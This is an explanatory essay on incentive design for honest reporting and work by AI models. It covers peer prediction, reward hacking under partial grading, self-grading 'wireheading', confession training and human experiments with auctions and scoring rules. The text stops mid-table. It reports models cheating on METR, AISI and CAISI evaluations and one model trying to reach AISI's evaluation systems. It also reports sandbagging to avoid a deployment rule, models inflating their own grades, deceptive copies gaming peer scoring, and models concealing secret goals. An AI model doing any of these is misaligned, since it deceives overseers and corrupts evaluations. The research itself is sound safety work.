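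Inaccurate work sometimes scored well. On news articles, summaries that added an invented conspiracy theory averaged 0.62 under the critic, close to the 0.64 for human-written summaries. The judge did much worse, scoring the conspiracy summaries 0.70 and the human ones 0.23. An invented story can still contain many details from the article, and Robertson and Koyejo stress that their score measures shared information, not correctness. They prove that an agent can't gain by distorting what it has observed, but the proof doesn't cover an agent that fills its answer with details the other responses are likely to include, and such an agent would have a good reason to predict its peers.

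Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, measure how much one model's answer helps a third model, called the expert, predict another model's answer. The score is

log P(B's answer | A's answer) − log P(B's answer),

where P is the probability the expert assigns. A gets credit only for making B's answer more predictable than it already was. In theory, honesty by everyone is the best-paying equilibrium if all the models share the same prior beliefs about how their answers are related.

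To test this as a training reward, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer with the higher peer score. The expert had only 135 million parameters. The second round of training restored most of the accuracy that the first had removed, and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

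Small experts also did well at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. A conventional judge did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap exceeded 100 times. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself, so it relies more on the answer it sees, and a lie harms its predictions more.

The score was a poor guide to whether a particular answer was correct. Its correlation with correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, while a conventional 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24. Averages over whole subjects gave a stronger correlation in mathematics (0.80) but a negative one in general knowledge (−0.56). Anyone using the method would need to test the expert on questions with known answers in the same field before trusting it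 on questions without known answers.

Real models don't share identical beliefs, so Qiu and colleagues also prove that honesty is approximately optimal in a large, varied group. Their bound adds two quantities, how much a single answer can reveal about another and how far beliefs differ. To limit the gain from lying to a tenth of that sum, with 95% confidence on a question with four possible answers, the theorem requires about 720 participants and 720 experts. Their training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem doesn't explain its success.

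Developers can also adapt the older schemes. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian truth serum as a training reward to make models less likely to tell users what they want to hear. The method assumes that respondents' opinions are independent given the overall distribution of answers, which is doubtful when the respondents are copies of one model.

### Copies that agree without communicating

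Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four copies of one Llama model, with some copies instructed to deceive and a 7-billion-parameter model as the expert. A single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored higher. The copies had not discussed what to say, but similar models with similar instructions presumably told similar lies, which made their answers easy to predict from one another. With a much smaller expert, honest copies still scored higher when two copies were deceptive, and the results were mixed only when three were.

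Copies can also score well by sharing honest mistakes. Suppose A and B always reach the same verdict, and each still calls 75% of proposals sound. Under the basic multi-task rule, they match every time on the same proposal and 62.5% of the time on different ones, so they score 0.375. That is five times the two independent reviewers' score, and A and B would get it even if every shared verdict were wrong. A developer who trained a model against its own copies would reward whatever biases the copies shared.

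Agents can also coordinate deliberately by using an easily seen feature of the task. Suppose half of the proposals are long, and both reviewers call the long ones flawed without reading them. They match every time on the same proposal and half the time on different ones, for a score of 0.5. Kong's rule doesn't prevent this, since its proof assumes that each agent has only the one opinion the designer wants to elicit. Reviewers who coordinate on length get an expected payment about 44 times that of honest reviewers. Humans need some way to settle on length as the signal, but a copy of an agent can predict what the other copy will choose by considering what it would choose itself.

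*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that this weakness is general. It considers schemes that use only the agents' reports and don't rely on knowing how the agents' opinions are related. For every such scheme, there are situations in which all the agents would earn more by reporting a shared signal that takes little effort to get than by doing the work and reporting honestly.

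One reply is to use less similar models. Qiu and colleagues repeated their tests with participants from three model families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. Small experts remained effective, so the method wasn't merely rewarding similarity to an honest majority. But models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so mixing them doesn't remove mistakes that come from that text.

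Shnayder and colleagues give a condition the designer can check. Agents don't gain by coordinating on an easily observed signal if their honest opinions are related strongly enough to score higher than any such signal could. In the example, honest reporting scores 0.075 and coordinating on length scores 0.5, so the condition is far from being met. It is most likely to hold when careful reviewers agree closely and the tasks have few obvious surface features in common.

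A more reliable remedy is to have a trusted reviewer check some of the work. Gao and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. Both score the checked answers against the trusted reviewer's, but one uses peer prediction for the rest and the other gives every unchecked answer a fixed number of points. Suppose the trusted reviewer's opinions are related to A's in the same way as B's are, the designer uses the multi-task rule for both comparisons, and A loses 0.0075 points by reading a proposal.

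- With a fixed payment for unchecked answers, A earns 0.075 more on a checked proposal by reading it than by going on length. Checking 10% of the proposals is therefore enough to make reading and honest reporting worthwhile, whatever B does.
- With peer prediction for unchecked answers, the designer also has to outweigh the 0.5 points that both reviewers can get from the length trick. Honesty becomes the better-paying option only when the designer checks about 87% of the proposals.

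Multiplying all the scores by ten would lower the first figure to 1%, but the second only to about 85%, because the reward for coordinating grows too. Gao and colleagues prove that, under natural conditions, the fixed payment needs no more checks than any of the peer-prediction schemes they examined. The fixed payment also makes honesty a dominant strategy, so A has no reason to think about B. A designer who can check a random sample of answers should therefore usually do so rather than compare agents with one another. Peer prediction is still an option when no trusted reviewer is good enough to check even a sample, but that is also when a shared error is hardest to notice.

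### Using reports about peers to control an agent

The schemes above assume that agents care only about their scores. Bergemann and colleagues consider agents that also have private goals. They conclude that the designer can bring about any outcome if rewards are free and unlimited, and agents of different types hold different beliefs about one another.

In a simplified case, a model with a hidden goal assigns a 40% chance to another model having the same goal, while a model without the goal assigns 20%. The designer asks each model whether it has the goal, converts the answer into the matching forecast of the other model's answer, and multiplies the forecast's Brier score by *K*. If the other model is honest, a model that falsely denies having the goal loses 0.04*K* on average. If hiding the goal is worth 5 points, any *K* above 125 makes the expected loss from lying larger than the gain.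 Once the designer knows each model's goals, it can add rewards that cancel the model's private gain from each action and make obedience the best choice.

The required size of *K* depends on how much the beliefs differ. If the two forecasts differed by one percentage point instead of 20, *K* would have to exceed 50,000, and if they were identical, no *K* would be enough. Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark, comparable to Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean's 1988 result on using bidders' beliefs about each other in auctions. They acknowledge that current AI systems may not have such elaborate beliefs about other agents.

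Rewards in training are only numbers, so a developer can make them very large without spending more. They may not have the intended effect, though, because a routine normalisation step can cancel the size of a penalty, as He and his colleagues found with confidence thresholds. Large rewards can also strengthen the wrong equilibrium. In the simplified case, if the other model will deny having the goal, denying it too gives an expected error of 0.04, and admitting it gives 0.16. An honest model then loses 0.12*K* on top of the 5 points, so raising *K* gives two lying models a stronger incentive to keep lying. Copies of one model are especially likely to end up in this equilibrium, because each can predict the other's answer from its own.

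## Scoring work when the grader sees only part of its quality

Developers mostly score language models on work, such as a software patch or an essay, rather than on stated beliefs. The theorems about truthful reporting don't carry over to work, because a patch can be better or worse but doesn't match or contradict anything the agent believes. Improving it usually takes effort.

The grader also sees only partial evidence of a patch's quality, such as which tests it passed, and the score can depend only on that evidence. Suppose two patches pass the same 20 tests, but one of them also handles unusual inputs that the tests don't cover. The evidence is the same for both patches, so every scoring formula gives them the same score. If the better patch takes more effort, an agent that wants a high score for little effort will submit the worse one. A strictly proper scoring rule can't help, because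 it needs a recorded outcome and nobody records what happens on the unusual inputs. An agent that knows which inputs the tests cover can ignore the rest, so this knowledge helps it get a high score with less effort.

### How a score redirects effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied the same problem among employees. Their opening example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the basic skills the tests measure and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and argued that a fixed wage would be better.

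Suppose a coding agent has 100 units of effort to divide between a program's speed and its security, and the grader tests only speed. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, so each additional unit of effort improves it less. The developer values the program at the sum of its speed and security.

Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume that an hour of work is equally hard for the worker whichever task it goes to. Moving effort from security to speed is then no harder for the agent, so even a tiny reward for speed leads the agent to put all its effort there. The developer gets a program worth 10, when an even split would have produced one worth 14.1. The reward may also make the agent work harder, but total effort would have to double, to 200 units, to bring the value back to 14.1.

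In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, people will do some work without a bonus and are willing to divide it as the employer asks, so a fixed wage can beat a bonus. They prove that a fixed wage is better whenever the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured quality, at least among pay schemes that are linear in measured performance. This holds even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

If tested work displaces only some untested work, a smaller bonus is best. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for a unit of tested work is its value minus the value of the untested work it displaces. If a unit is worth 1 and displaces half a unit of untested work worth 1.2 per unit, the bonus should be 0.4. When the two kinds of work help each other, as when writing clear code makes it easier to pass the tests, the bonus should be more than the tested unit's value of 1.

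Wang and Huang (2026) apply this theory to AI agents in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that a trained model behaves as if maximising λ times its score plus (1 − λ) times the developer's true value, where λ is between 0 and 1. The table shows their formula applied to the coding example.

| Weight on the score (λ) | Effort on speed | Effort on security | Value to the developer |
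|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 36 | 14.0 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Wang and Huang prove that the developer always loses something if λ is above zero and the grader leaves any quality unchecked. They conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". But the proof doesn't establish how large the loss is, and in this example it is only 1% when λ is 0.25. Neglecting security is also a mild kind of reward hacking.

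Now suppose the agent cares only about its score and knows that the grader will test just one of the two qualities, but thinks each is equally likely. Its best plan is to split its effort evenly, for a score of 7.1. If it knew which quality the grader would test, it would put all its effort there and score 10. The value of evaluator information is therefore 2.9.

### Cheating on official evaluations

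Models also exploit faults in the tests themselves. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted the model's cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, although it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate.

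The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, which limit how a model may reach the solution. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model analysed tried to cheat, though none had been told to. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI considers its figures lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheats, and infers that the details of training matter a great deal.

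Models attempt to cheat much more often than they succeed. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old evaluation logs and found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. On a set of 498 real software bugs, for example, it found that one model passed five tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug. It found no such cases for the four other models.

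These counts show that current evaluations leave many gaps that a model could benefit from finding, but they don't measure evaluator-modelling. NIST's *Background*, written to accompany CAISI's findings, defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule. The models AISI tested often didn't mention the cheating in their chains of thought, and some may not have considered the grader.

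### When a model writes its own grade

The problem is worst when a model's reward is the grade it gives itself. Developers increasingly use models' judgements of their own answers in training, so Africa and Ting (2026) study this case in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* *Wireheading*, a term from experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes, means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.

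Their lemma assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that one action is always available and always earns 1, however bad the work. Honest work earns at most *r* on average, where *r* is less than 1. A reward one step later counts γ times as much, with γ below 1. An agent that always takes the manipulating action collects

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

and no plan can collect more. An agent that works honestly for one step, and then does the best it can, collects at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − *r*, so manipulating is strictly better at every step, however much the agent cares about the future.

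The lemma adds little to its assumptions, but self-grading satisfies them exactly. The manipulating action is for the model to give itself full marks, and any model that sometimes makes mistakes would earn less by grading itself honestly. Lying is a dominant strategy, so the value of evaluator information is zero, as it was for the forecaster that knew it faced the absolute-error rule.

Africa and Ting trained two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. They compared three conditions.

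- In the control condition, the model gave no grade, and its reward was an external measure of accuracy.
- In the "honest" condition, the model graded itself, but the reward was still the external measure.
- In the self-grading condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

On summaries, the self-grading Llama model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Self-grades exceeded accuracy by as much as 0.92 on this task, but by only about 0.20 on film reviews. Mistral got 75% of the arithmetic right while overgrading itself, so a model can learn to do a task and to inflate its grades at the same time.

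When the reward did not depend on the grade, summary grades still exceeded accuracy by about 0.55, so the reward explains only part of the 0.92 gap. Africa and Ting attribute the rest to overconfidence, but some of it may come from comparing two different scales. They measured the accuracy of summaries with ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary, so a good summary can score low. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the gap was close to zero or negative.

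A model that can interfere with its grader may not need formal control over the grade. Wang and Huang conjecture that agents above some level of ability will find it worth the effort to make their work harder to assess. They have only a partial argument for this, but AISI describes one test, accidentally made unsolvable, in which a model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems.

### Widening the checks

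The most direct remedy is to check more aspects of the work. If the grader tests security as well as speed and adds the two results, the coding agent does best by splitting its effort evenly between them, and knowing more about the grader would not help it.

Wang and Huang argue that developers can't keep this up as agents gain tools. They count at least one quality for each tool (whether the agent uses it correctly) and one for each pair of tools that interact (whether one tool's output is suitable input for the other). If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. A developer who can afford five checks per tool covers 91% of the qualities with 10 tools and 10% with 100. To maintain full coverage, spending on evaluation would have to grow with the square of the number of tools.

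This count probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because many interactions matter little, and a check on one quality often encourages work on others. Wang and Huang accept that checks can have this effect but say that some neglect will remain. They also argue that a judge who reads everything and gives one overall mark covers only one dimension of quality. This seems wrong, because in the coding example the sum of speed and security is a single number and still leads to the even split. The mark has to rise with each quality by the right amount, which it won't do if the judge overlooks security holes, however many separate marks the judge gives. Wang and Huang predict that the same model will neglect unchecked qualities more when it has more tools, but they report no experiments.

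Evaluators can also look at how a model reached its result. CAISI warns that spot-checks of transcripts may miss infrequent cheating, and recommends using AI tools to search every transcript. But if a developer also uses such a tool to set rewards, the tool becomes part of the grader, and a model can increase its reward by predicting what the tool misses.

### Hiding or randomising the checks

An agent that doesn't know what the grader will check has an incentive to do everything reasonably well. Jeremy Bentham made this argument in 1830 for keeping the content of civil service examinations secret. In the coding example, an agent unsure whether the grader will test speed or security splits its effort evenly between the two, as the developer wants.

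In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) work out when the benefits of secrecy outweigh its drawbacks. In their model, a worker has two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. If the employer announces fixed rates of pay for each task, at least one type of worker will neglect a task entirely, even if the employer offers a choice of contracts. The employer can instead commit to waiting until the work is done and then choosing at random between two pay schedules, one favouring each task. A worker who dislikes risk will then put effort into both tasks as insurance.

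For instance, suppose an agent has 100 units of effort, and each unit produces either 1.1 units of speed or 1 unit of security, with no diminishing returns. If the grader rewards both equally, the agent puts all its effort into speed. If a coin toss decides which one the grader rewards, and the agent values a reward at its square root, it puts about 52 units into speed and 48 into security. But an agent that cares only about its average reward will still put everything into speed. Reinforcement learning generally aims to raise average reward, so the coin toss may not make a model in training balance its effort. The balance would have to come from diminishing returns, as in the earlier example, or from a score that flattens out.

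Secrecy also means the employer must pay workers who dislike risk more, to make up for the added uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues prove that some openly announced contract is better than a secret one if the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker minds risk too little to balance the tasks, or if the employer doesn't much need them balanced. Secrecy works best when the worker finds the two tasks almost equally easy.

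Hiding the criteria makes the evaluator harder to model, but an agent can still gain by modelling it. The coding agent that splits its effort evenly would raise its score from 7.1 to 10 by finding out what the grader tests, and the developer's value would then fall from 14.1 to 10. As with a secret cutoff for approval, the agent benefits from discovering what is hidden, whereas a bidder in a second-price auction gains nothing from learning a rival's bid. A fixed set of hidden tests is especially weak protection in training, since the model is scored repeatedly on the same tests and may come to fit them without ever seeing them.

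A designer can do better by drawing the check at random after the agent has submitted its work, and dividing the result by that check's chance of being drawn. If speed and security each have a chance of one half, the coding agent's average score is exactly the sum of the two qualities. The agent can know the whole procedure and still do best by splitting its effort evenly, because the check hasn't been drawn yet when it does the work. This applies the method of checking a random fraction of forecasts to parts of a piece of work, and it adds noise in the same way. It covers only qualities that somebody can check, so an agent that knows readability is never drawn will neglect it.

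### Weakening the reward

Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for a fixed wage suggests optimising less strongly for the score. In Wang and Huang's formula this means lowering λ, and cutting it from 0.5 to 0.25 recovers most of the loss in the coding example. A developer might train on the score for fewer steps, or penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Scaling down the reward may have no effect if the training algorithm normalises rewards.

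A fixed wage works in the economic model because people will do some work without a bonus and follow instructions about how to divide it among tasks. A language model's equivalent is whatever habits of careful work it learned in earlier training. If those habits are poor, weakening the reward leaves them in place, and the model learns nothing from a completely flat reward.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend splitting the work, so that one worker does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the hard-to-measure tasks under weak incentives. A developer could reward one model strongly for passing tests and leave security review to another model whose training never rewarded test results. The separation fails if the first model can produce insecure code that looks secure to the second.

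They also recommend restricting what workers can do when their performance is hard to measure, since removing a tempting alternative has much the same effect as rewarding the intended work. Evaluators already do this. NIST reports that Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online, and that performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks. The restriction closes a loophole the evaluator knows about but leaves any others open.

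### A separate report, scored only for honesty

A developer can leave the main score as it is and ask the model afterwards what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to give such reports. After the model answers, it is asked in a further message for a confession, in which it lists the instructions and aims its answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.

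The confession must not affect the score for the answer. Suppose cheating on a task earns 1 point and an honest confession earns 0.5. If the developer took back the point after an admission, confessing would leave the model with 0.5 points instead of 1. The task score would then give the model a reason to hide the cheating, just as approval gave an agent a reason to misstate its confidence. OpenAI avoids this by applying the confession reward only to the confession, so an admission neither raises nor lowers the reward for the answer. Training therefore also doesn't encourage the model to misbehave just to have something to confess.

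OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure appears to include cases where the model behaved well in the total. If the model misbehaved in 40% of all cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 11% of the cases where it misbehaved.

The reward model that scores confessions can also make mistakes, so the model being trained might learn to deceive it. Barak, Wu and colleagues argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026) that honesty is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, so it scores higher by cheating. When it is then asked to confess, a lie may again have a 50% chance of succeeding, but the model can instead show exactly how it cheated, which a judge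 can easily verify. If the judge accepts such an admission more than half the time, the model scores higher by being honest.

OpenAI tested this by using the same weak judge to grade both answers and confessions, on tasks that required sentences of specified lengths. The judge was bad at counting words, and the model learned to fool it in its answers, for instance by labelling sentences with false word counts. But the model's confessions became more accurate during training. By the end, it confessed in nearly 100% of cases where it had violated the length requirement.

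A false word count, though, is easy to explain and verify. With subtler tampering, the judge might notice only 1% of the time if the model kept quiet, while an honest explanation might confuse the judge into rejecting it 5% of the time. If an accepted confession earns 1 point and a rejected one earns nothing, the model averages 0.99 points by staying silent and 0.95 by being honest. A penalty of more than 4 points for concealment would reverse the incentive, but training would rarely apply it because the judge would rarely catch the model. The judge sees only part of a confession's quality, as with other work, so a model that could predict what the judge would miss could still use that knowledge to score higher.

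Barak and colleagues report one test where confessions seemed to get worse with training. The model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a motive for sandbagging. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it did so to avoid triggering that rule. An evaluator would therefore miss the reason, which is what matters most in such a test. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may answer honestly about what it is asked to report and leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

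Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, found that a little training in admitting simple errors can lead a model to admit much more serious things. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. Each included an answer to a factual question, wrong in half the cases, and ended with a truthful statement about whether the answer was right. They then gave the model long tasks with a second goal that it was told to conceal, such as helping a user plan a trip while sharing the user's location with an outsider. When asked directly, the original model always denied having a secret goal, while the fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it. When the fine-tuned model had no secret goal, it claimed to have one at most 1% of the time.

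The training didn't significantly change how often the model carried out its secret goal. The goals were written in the model's instructions, so the experiment shows that the model will disclose a goal it was given, but not that it would disclose one it had picked up in training. In later work, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to report its own covert misbehaviour through a special tool, which cut the rate of undetected successful attacks from 56% to 6% (*Training agents to self-report misbehavior*).

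Asking a model that lacks such training is much less reliable. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models didn't consistently acknowledge it. They described it as wrong less than half the time, in some cases perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules.

OpenAI can keep an admission from lowering the score for an answer, but even a well-trained confession can have consequences beyond the training reward. Developers read confessions so that they can correct a model or hold back its release, and a model that wants to avoid those consequences has a reason to conceal what would trigger them. OpenAI can't promise to ignore what it learns, because then confessions would be useless.

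## Making it obvious that truth-telling is safe

A rule that makes honesty the best strategy saves an agent effort only if the agent can tell that honesty is best. An agent that misses or doubts this still has a reason to study its rivals or its grader. Experiments show that many people miss it, even in Vickrey's auction.

### Overbidding in the second-price auction

Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, ran second-price auctions with business and economics students at the University of Houston. The item was worth a different random amount, up to $28.30, to each bidder, and after every auction the students saw everyone's bids and values. With five bidders, 67% of bids were more than five cents above the bidder's value, 27% were within five cents of it and 6% were below. With ten bidders, 58% were above. The bids above value were mistakes, because bidding above value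 can't help a bidder, whatever their attitude to risk.

To notice that overbidding is a mistake, a bidder has to ask what she gains in the auctions she wins only because she overbid. Kagel and Levin think people don't naturally ask this. Bidders may instead believe that a higher bid improves their chances at little cost, since someone else's bid sets the price. They rarely learn otherwise from experience. With five bidders, the winner lost money only a quarter of the time, and a given bidder lost money in about one auction in twenty. Only 2 of 21 students finished with a run of five or more bids exactly equal to their values.

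### What a clock changes

In an ascending clock auction, the price starts low and rises. Each bidder can quit at any time, and the last one left wins and pays the price on the clock. Planning to quit at 30 has the same effect as submitting a sealed bid of 30 in a second-price auction, as long as bidders can't see when their rivals quit. But it is easier to see why the plan is a good one in the clock auction.

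Li captures the difference with a stricter form of strategyproofness. A mechanism is *obviously strategyproof* if, wherever an agent could first depart from truthful play, the worst result of staying truthful is at least as good as the best result of departing. The table shows this test applied to a bidder who values the item at 30.

| Decision | Worst result of truthful play | Best result of departing |
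|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid: 30 (truthful) or 40 | 0, if a rival bids more than 30 | Nearly 30, if the rivals bid almost nothing |
| Clock at 29: stay until 30 (truthful) or quit now | 0 | 0 |
| Clock at 31: quit now (truthful) or stay | 0 | 0, if she quits later (winning would lose her at least 1) |

The sealed bid fails the test because the best result of bidding 40 is better than the worst result of bidding 30. To see that 30 is still the right bid, she has to compare the two bids separately for each possible rival bid. She doesn't need to do this in the clock auction. When the price is 29, quitting gives her nothing, and she can't do worse by staying if she quits at 30. When the price is 31, she has nothing to gain by staying, and if she wins she will pay more than the item is worth to her.

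Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when an agent could recognise it as dominant knowing only which results might follow each choice. Such an agent can't tell a second-price auction from a third-price one, because in both it either wins and pays no more than its bid, or loses and pays nothing. This matters because bidding above value can be profitable in a third-price auction, and in Kagel and Levin's third-price auctions more than 80% of bids were above value. An obviously dominant strategy is best under every rule the agent could confuse with the real one in this way, so the agent gains nothing by finding out which of those rules applies.

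Li also tested the idea on 144 people at Ohio State University, in groups of four, without advising them how to play. Half the groups used sealed bids and half used a clock. Over the first five rounds, the price differed from the honest-bidding price by an average of $8.04 with sealed bids and $3.19 with the clock. Over the next five, the average differences fell to $4.99 and $1.77. These are large errors, since the winner's expected profit under honest bidding was only about $4.

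In another of Li's games, players received money prizes in order of priority. Everyone could see what each prize was worth, from nothing to $1.25, so ranking them honestly just meant listing them from largest to smallest. When players submitted rankings, 36% of games ended differently than they would have under honest play, compared with only 7% when players took turns picking from the remaining prizes.

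Li's clock auction differs from the sealed one in several ways, but only one of them makes honesty obvious in the formal sense. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021), in *Obviousness around the clock*, repeated the auctions and added intermediate formats. In one, people submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock auction run on those bids. In another, they bid live but couldn't see their rivals quit. After the first three rounds, watching the clock accounted for about half of the clock auction's improvement over the sealed one, and seeing rivals quit accounted for almost 40%. Bidding live, the step that matters in Li's theory, accounted for 12%, which was not statistically significant.

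Live bidding did help in the opening round of the standard auctions. It gave no such advantage in an unfamiliar variant that added a random amount to the price, so the early benefit may have come from people's familiarity with rising prices. A designer may be able to keep sealed reports and still get much of the benefit of live bidding by showing participants how the rule turns their reports into results.

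### Mistakes where the stakes are high

American medical graduates have much more at stake than laboratory bidders, and much more time to learn, when they rank the hospital training programmes, or residencies, they would like to join. The matching system is based on *deferred acceptance*. Each applicant is considered at their first choice, each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, and those it rejects move on to their next choice until there are no more rejections. The real system is slightly more complicated, but simulations of five years of matches found that at most nine applicants a year, out of at least 20,000, could have gained by misreporting their preferences. The organisers' website explains that honest ranking is best.

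*Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2016) analysed survey answers that 561 students at 23 medical schools gave after submitting their rankings but before learning the results. Of these students, 17% said their ranking was not their true order of preference. Only 5% said they had chosen it strategically, which is the clearer evidence of misunderstanding. Another 11% gave other reasons, often a partner or a location, and some of them may have thought that these don't count as "preferences".

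People may also under-report this behaviour. *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment* (Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, 2016) compared survey answers with actual rankings in Israel's match for psychology graduates and found that the surveys underestimated how often it occurred. Applicants there commonly ranked a place without funding above the same place with funding.

### When more information produces less truth

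Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* that explaining the incentives more fully can backfire. They studied the binarized scoring rule, in which a person's Brier score (one minus the squared error) is their chance of winning $8. An honest report gives the highest overall chance of winning, so the rule should encourage honesty in anyone who wants to win, however they feel about risk.

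A computer chose a red or a blue urn, and students at the University of Pittsburgh had to report the chance that it was red. The screen showed them that chance (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%), so the researchers knew what an honest report would be. About 60 students played ten rounds in each condition. In every condition, the instructions said that students would have the largest chance of winning if they reported their "most-accurate guess". The conditions varied in what else the students learned, and the table shows how often their reports differed from the chance on the screen.

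| Information in addition to the guarantee | All reports | True chance 50% | Other chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| Short verbal description of the payment rule | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Chance of winning they had earned, shown after each round: first two rounds | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| The same feedback: last two rounds | 34.2% | 25.5% | 40.6% |
| Full information: description, feedback, and the chances of winning for any report they considered | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
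| Full information plus a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |

False reports were almost twice as common with full information as with the guarantee alone. Students who received feedback started out as accurate as those who had only the guarantee, but became less accurate as they learned how the payments worked.

The chances of winning make a false report look attractive. Here they are for a student who knows that red has an 80% chance.

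| Report | If red | If blue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers the student's chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if it is blue. Because red is four times as likely, the overall chance falls by one point, an average loss of 8 cents. The trade still looks good to anyone who forgets that red is more likely, or who wants a good chance of winning with either urn. The full-information screen showed the chances of winning for each urn but not the overall chance. False reports in that condition tended towards 50%, and one student explained that a report of 50% gave a 75% chance of winning with either urn.

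The calculator supplied the missing column and reduced the errors, but they were still more common than with the guarantee alone. From the results for chances other than 50%, Danz and colleagues estimate that about 38% of the false reports would have occurred without any numbers. They attribute roughly 25% to difficulty in combining the two chances, and 37% to something else about the incentives. Risk aversion didn't predict who misreported. In a separate test, 162 people chose directly between pairs of chances like those in the table, with no mention of beliefs. Most didn't pick the pair with the best overall chance of winning, so the payoffs themselves seem to draw people towards the middle.

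The task made honesty unusually easy, since a student who didn't understand the payments could copy the number on the screen. In a harder version, students saw balls drawn from the urn and had to update their estimate. The effect was smaller but in the same direction. With full information, 33% of these estimates were more than 15 points from the correct answer, compared with 25–28% in most of the other conditions.

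Showing participants the payoffs can also change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, asking people how likely they were to come first in a group of four. When participants were given only the guarantee, men were 15 percentage points more confident than women who performed equally well. When they also saw the payoffs, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

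*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the middle. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a later comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in which payment schemes that in theory reward truth-telling didn't always produce better data than just asking people. Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision and attaching larger consequences to the answer. A designer who only needs to know whether a belief is above 30% may do better to ask just that.

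### Explaining why honesty is safe

The guarantee in that experiment was an instruction without a reason. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues tested descriptions that give a reason but no advice in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024). Their 542 participants, about half of them Cornell students and the rest recruited online, each studied one of five descriptions. They then played ten rounds of deferred acceptance against three computerised participants, for prizes worth different amounts of money. Afterwards, they answered 18 questions about whether a different ranking could have got them a better prize and what ranking would earn the most.

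| Description | Score on the questions | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |
| Full procedure, explained in the usual way | 56% | 56% |
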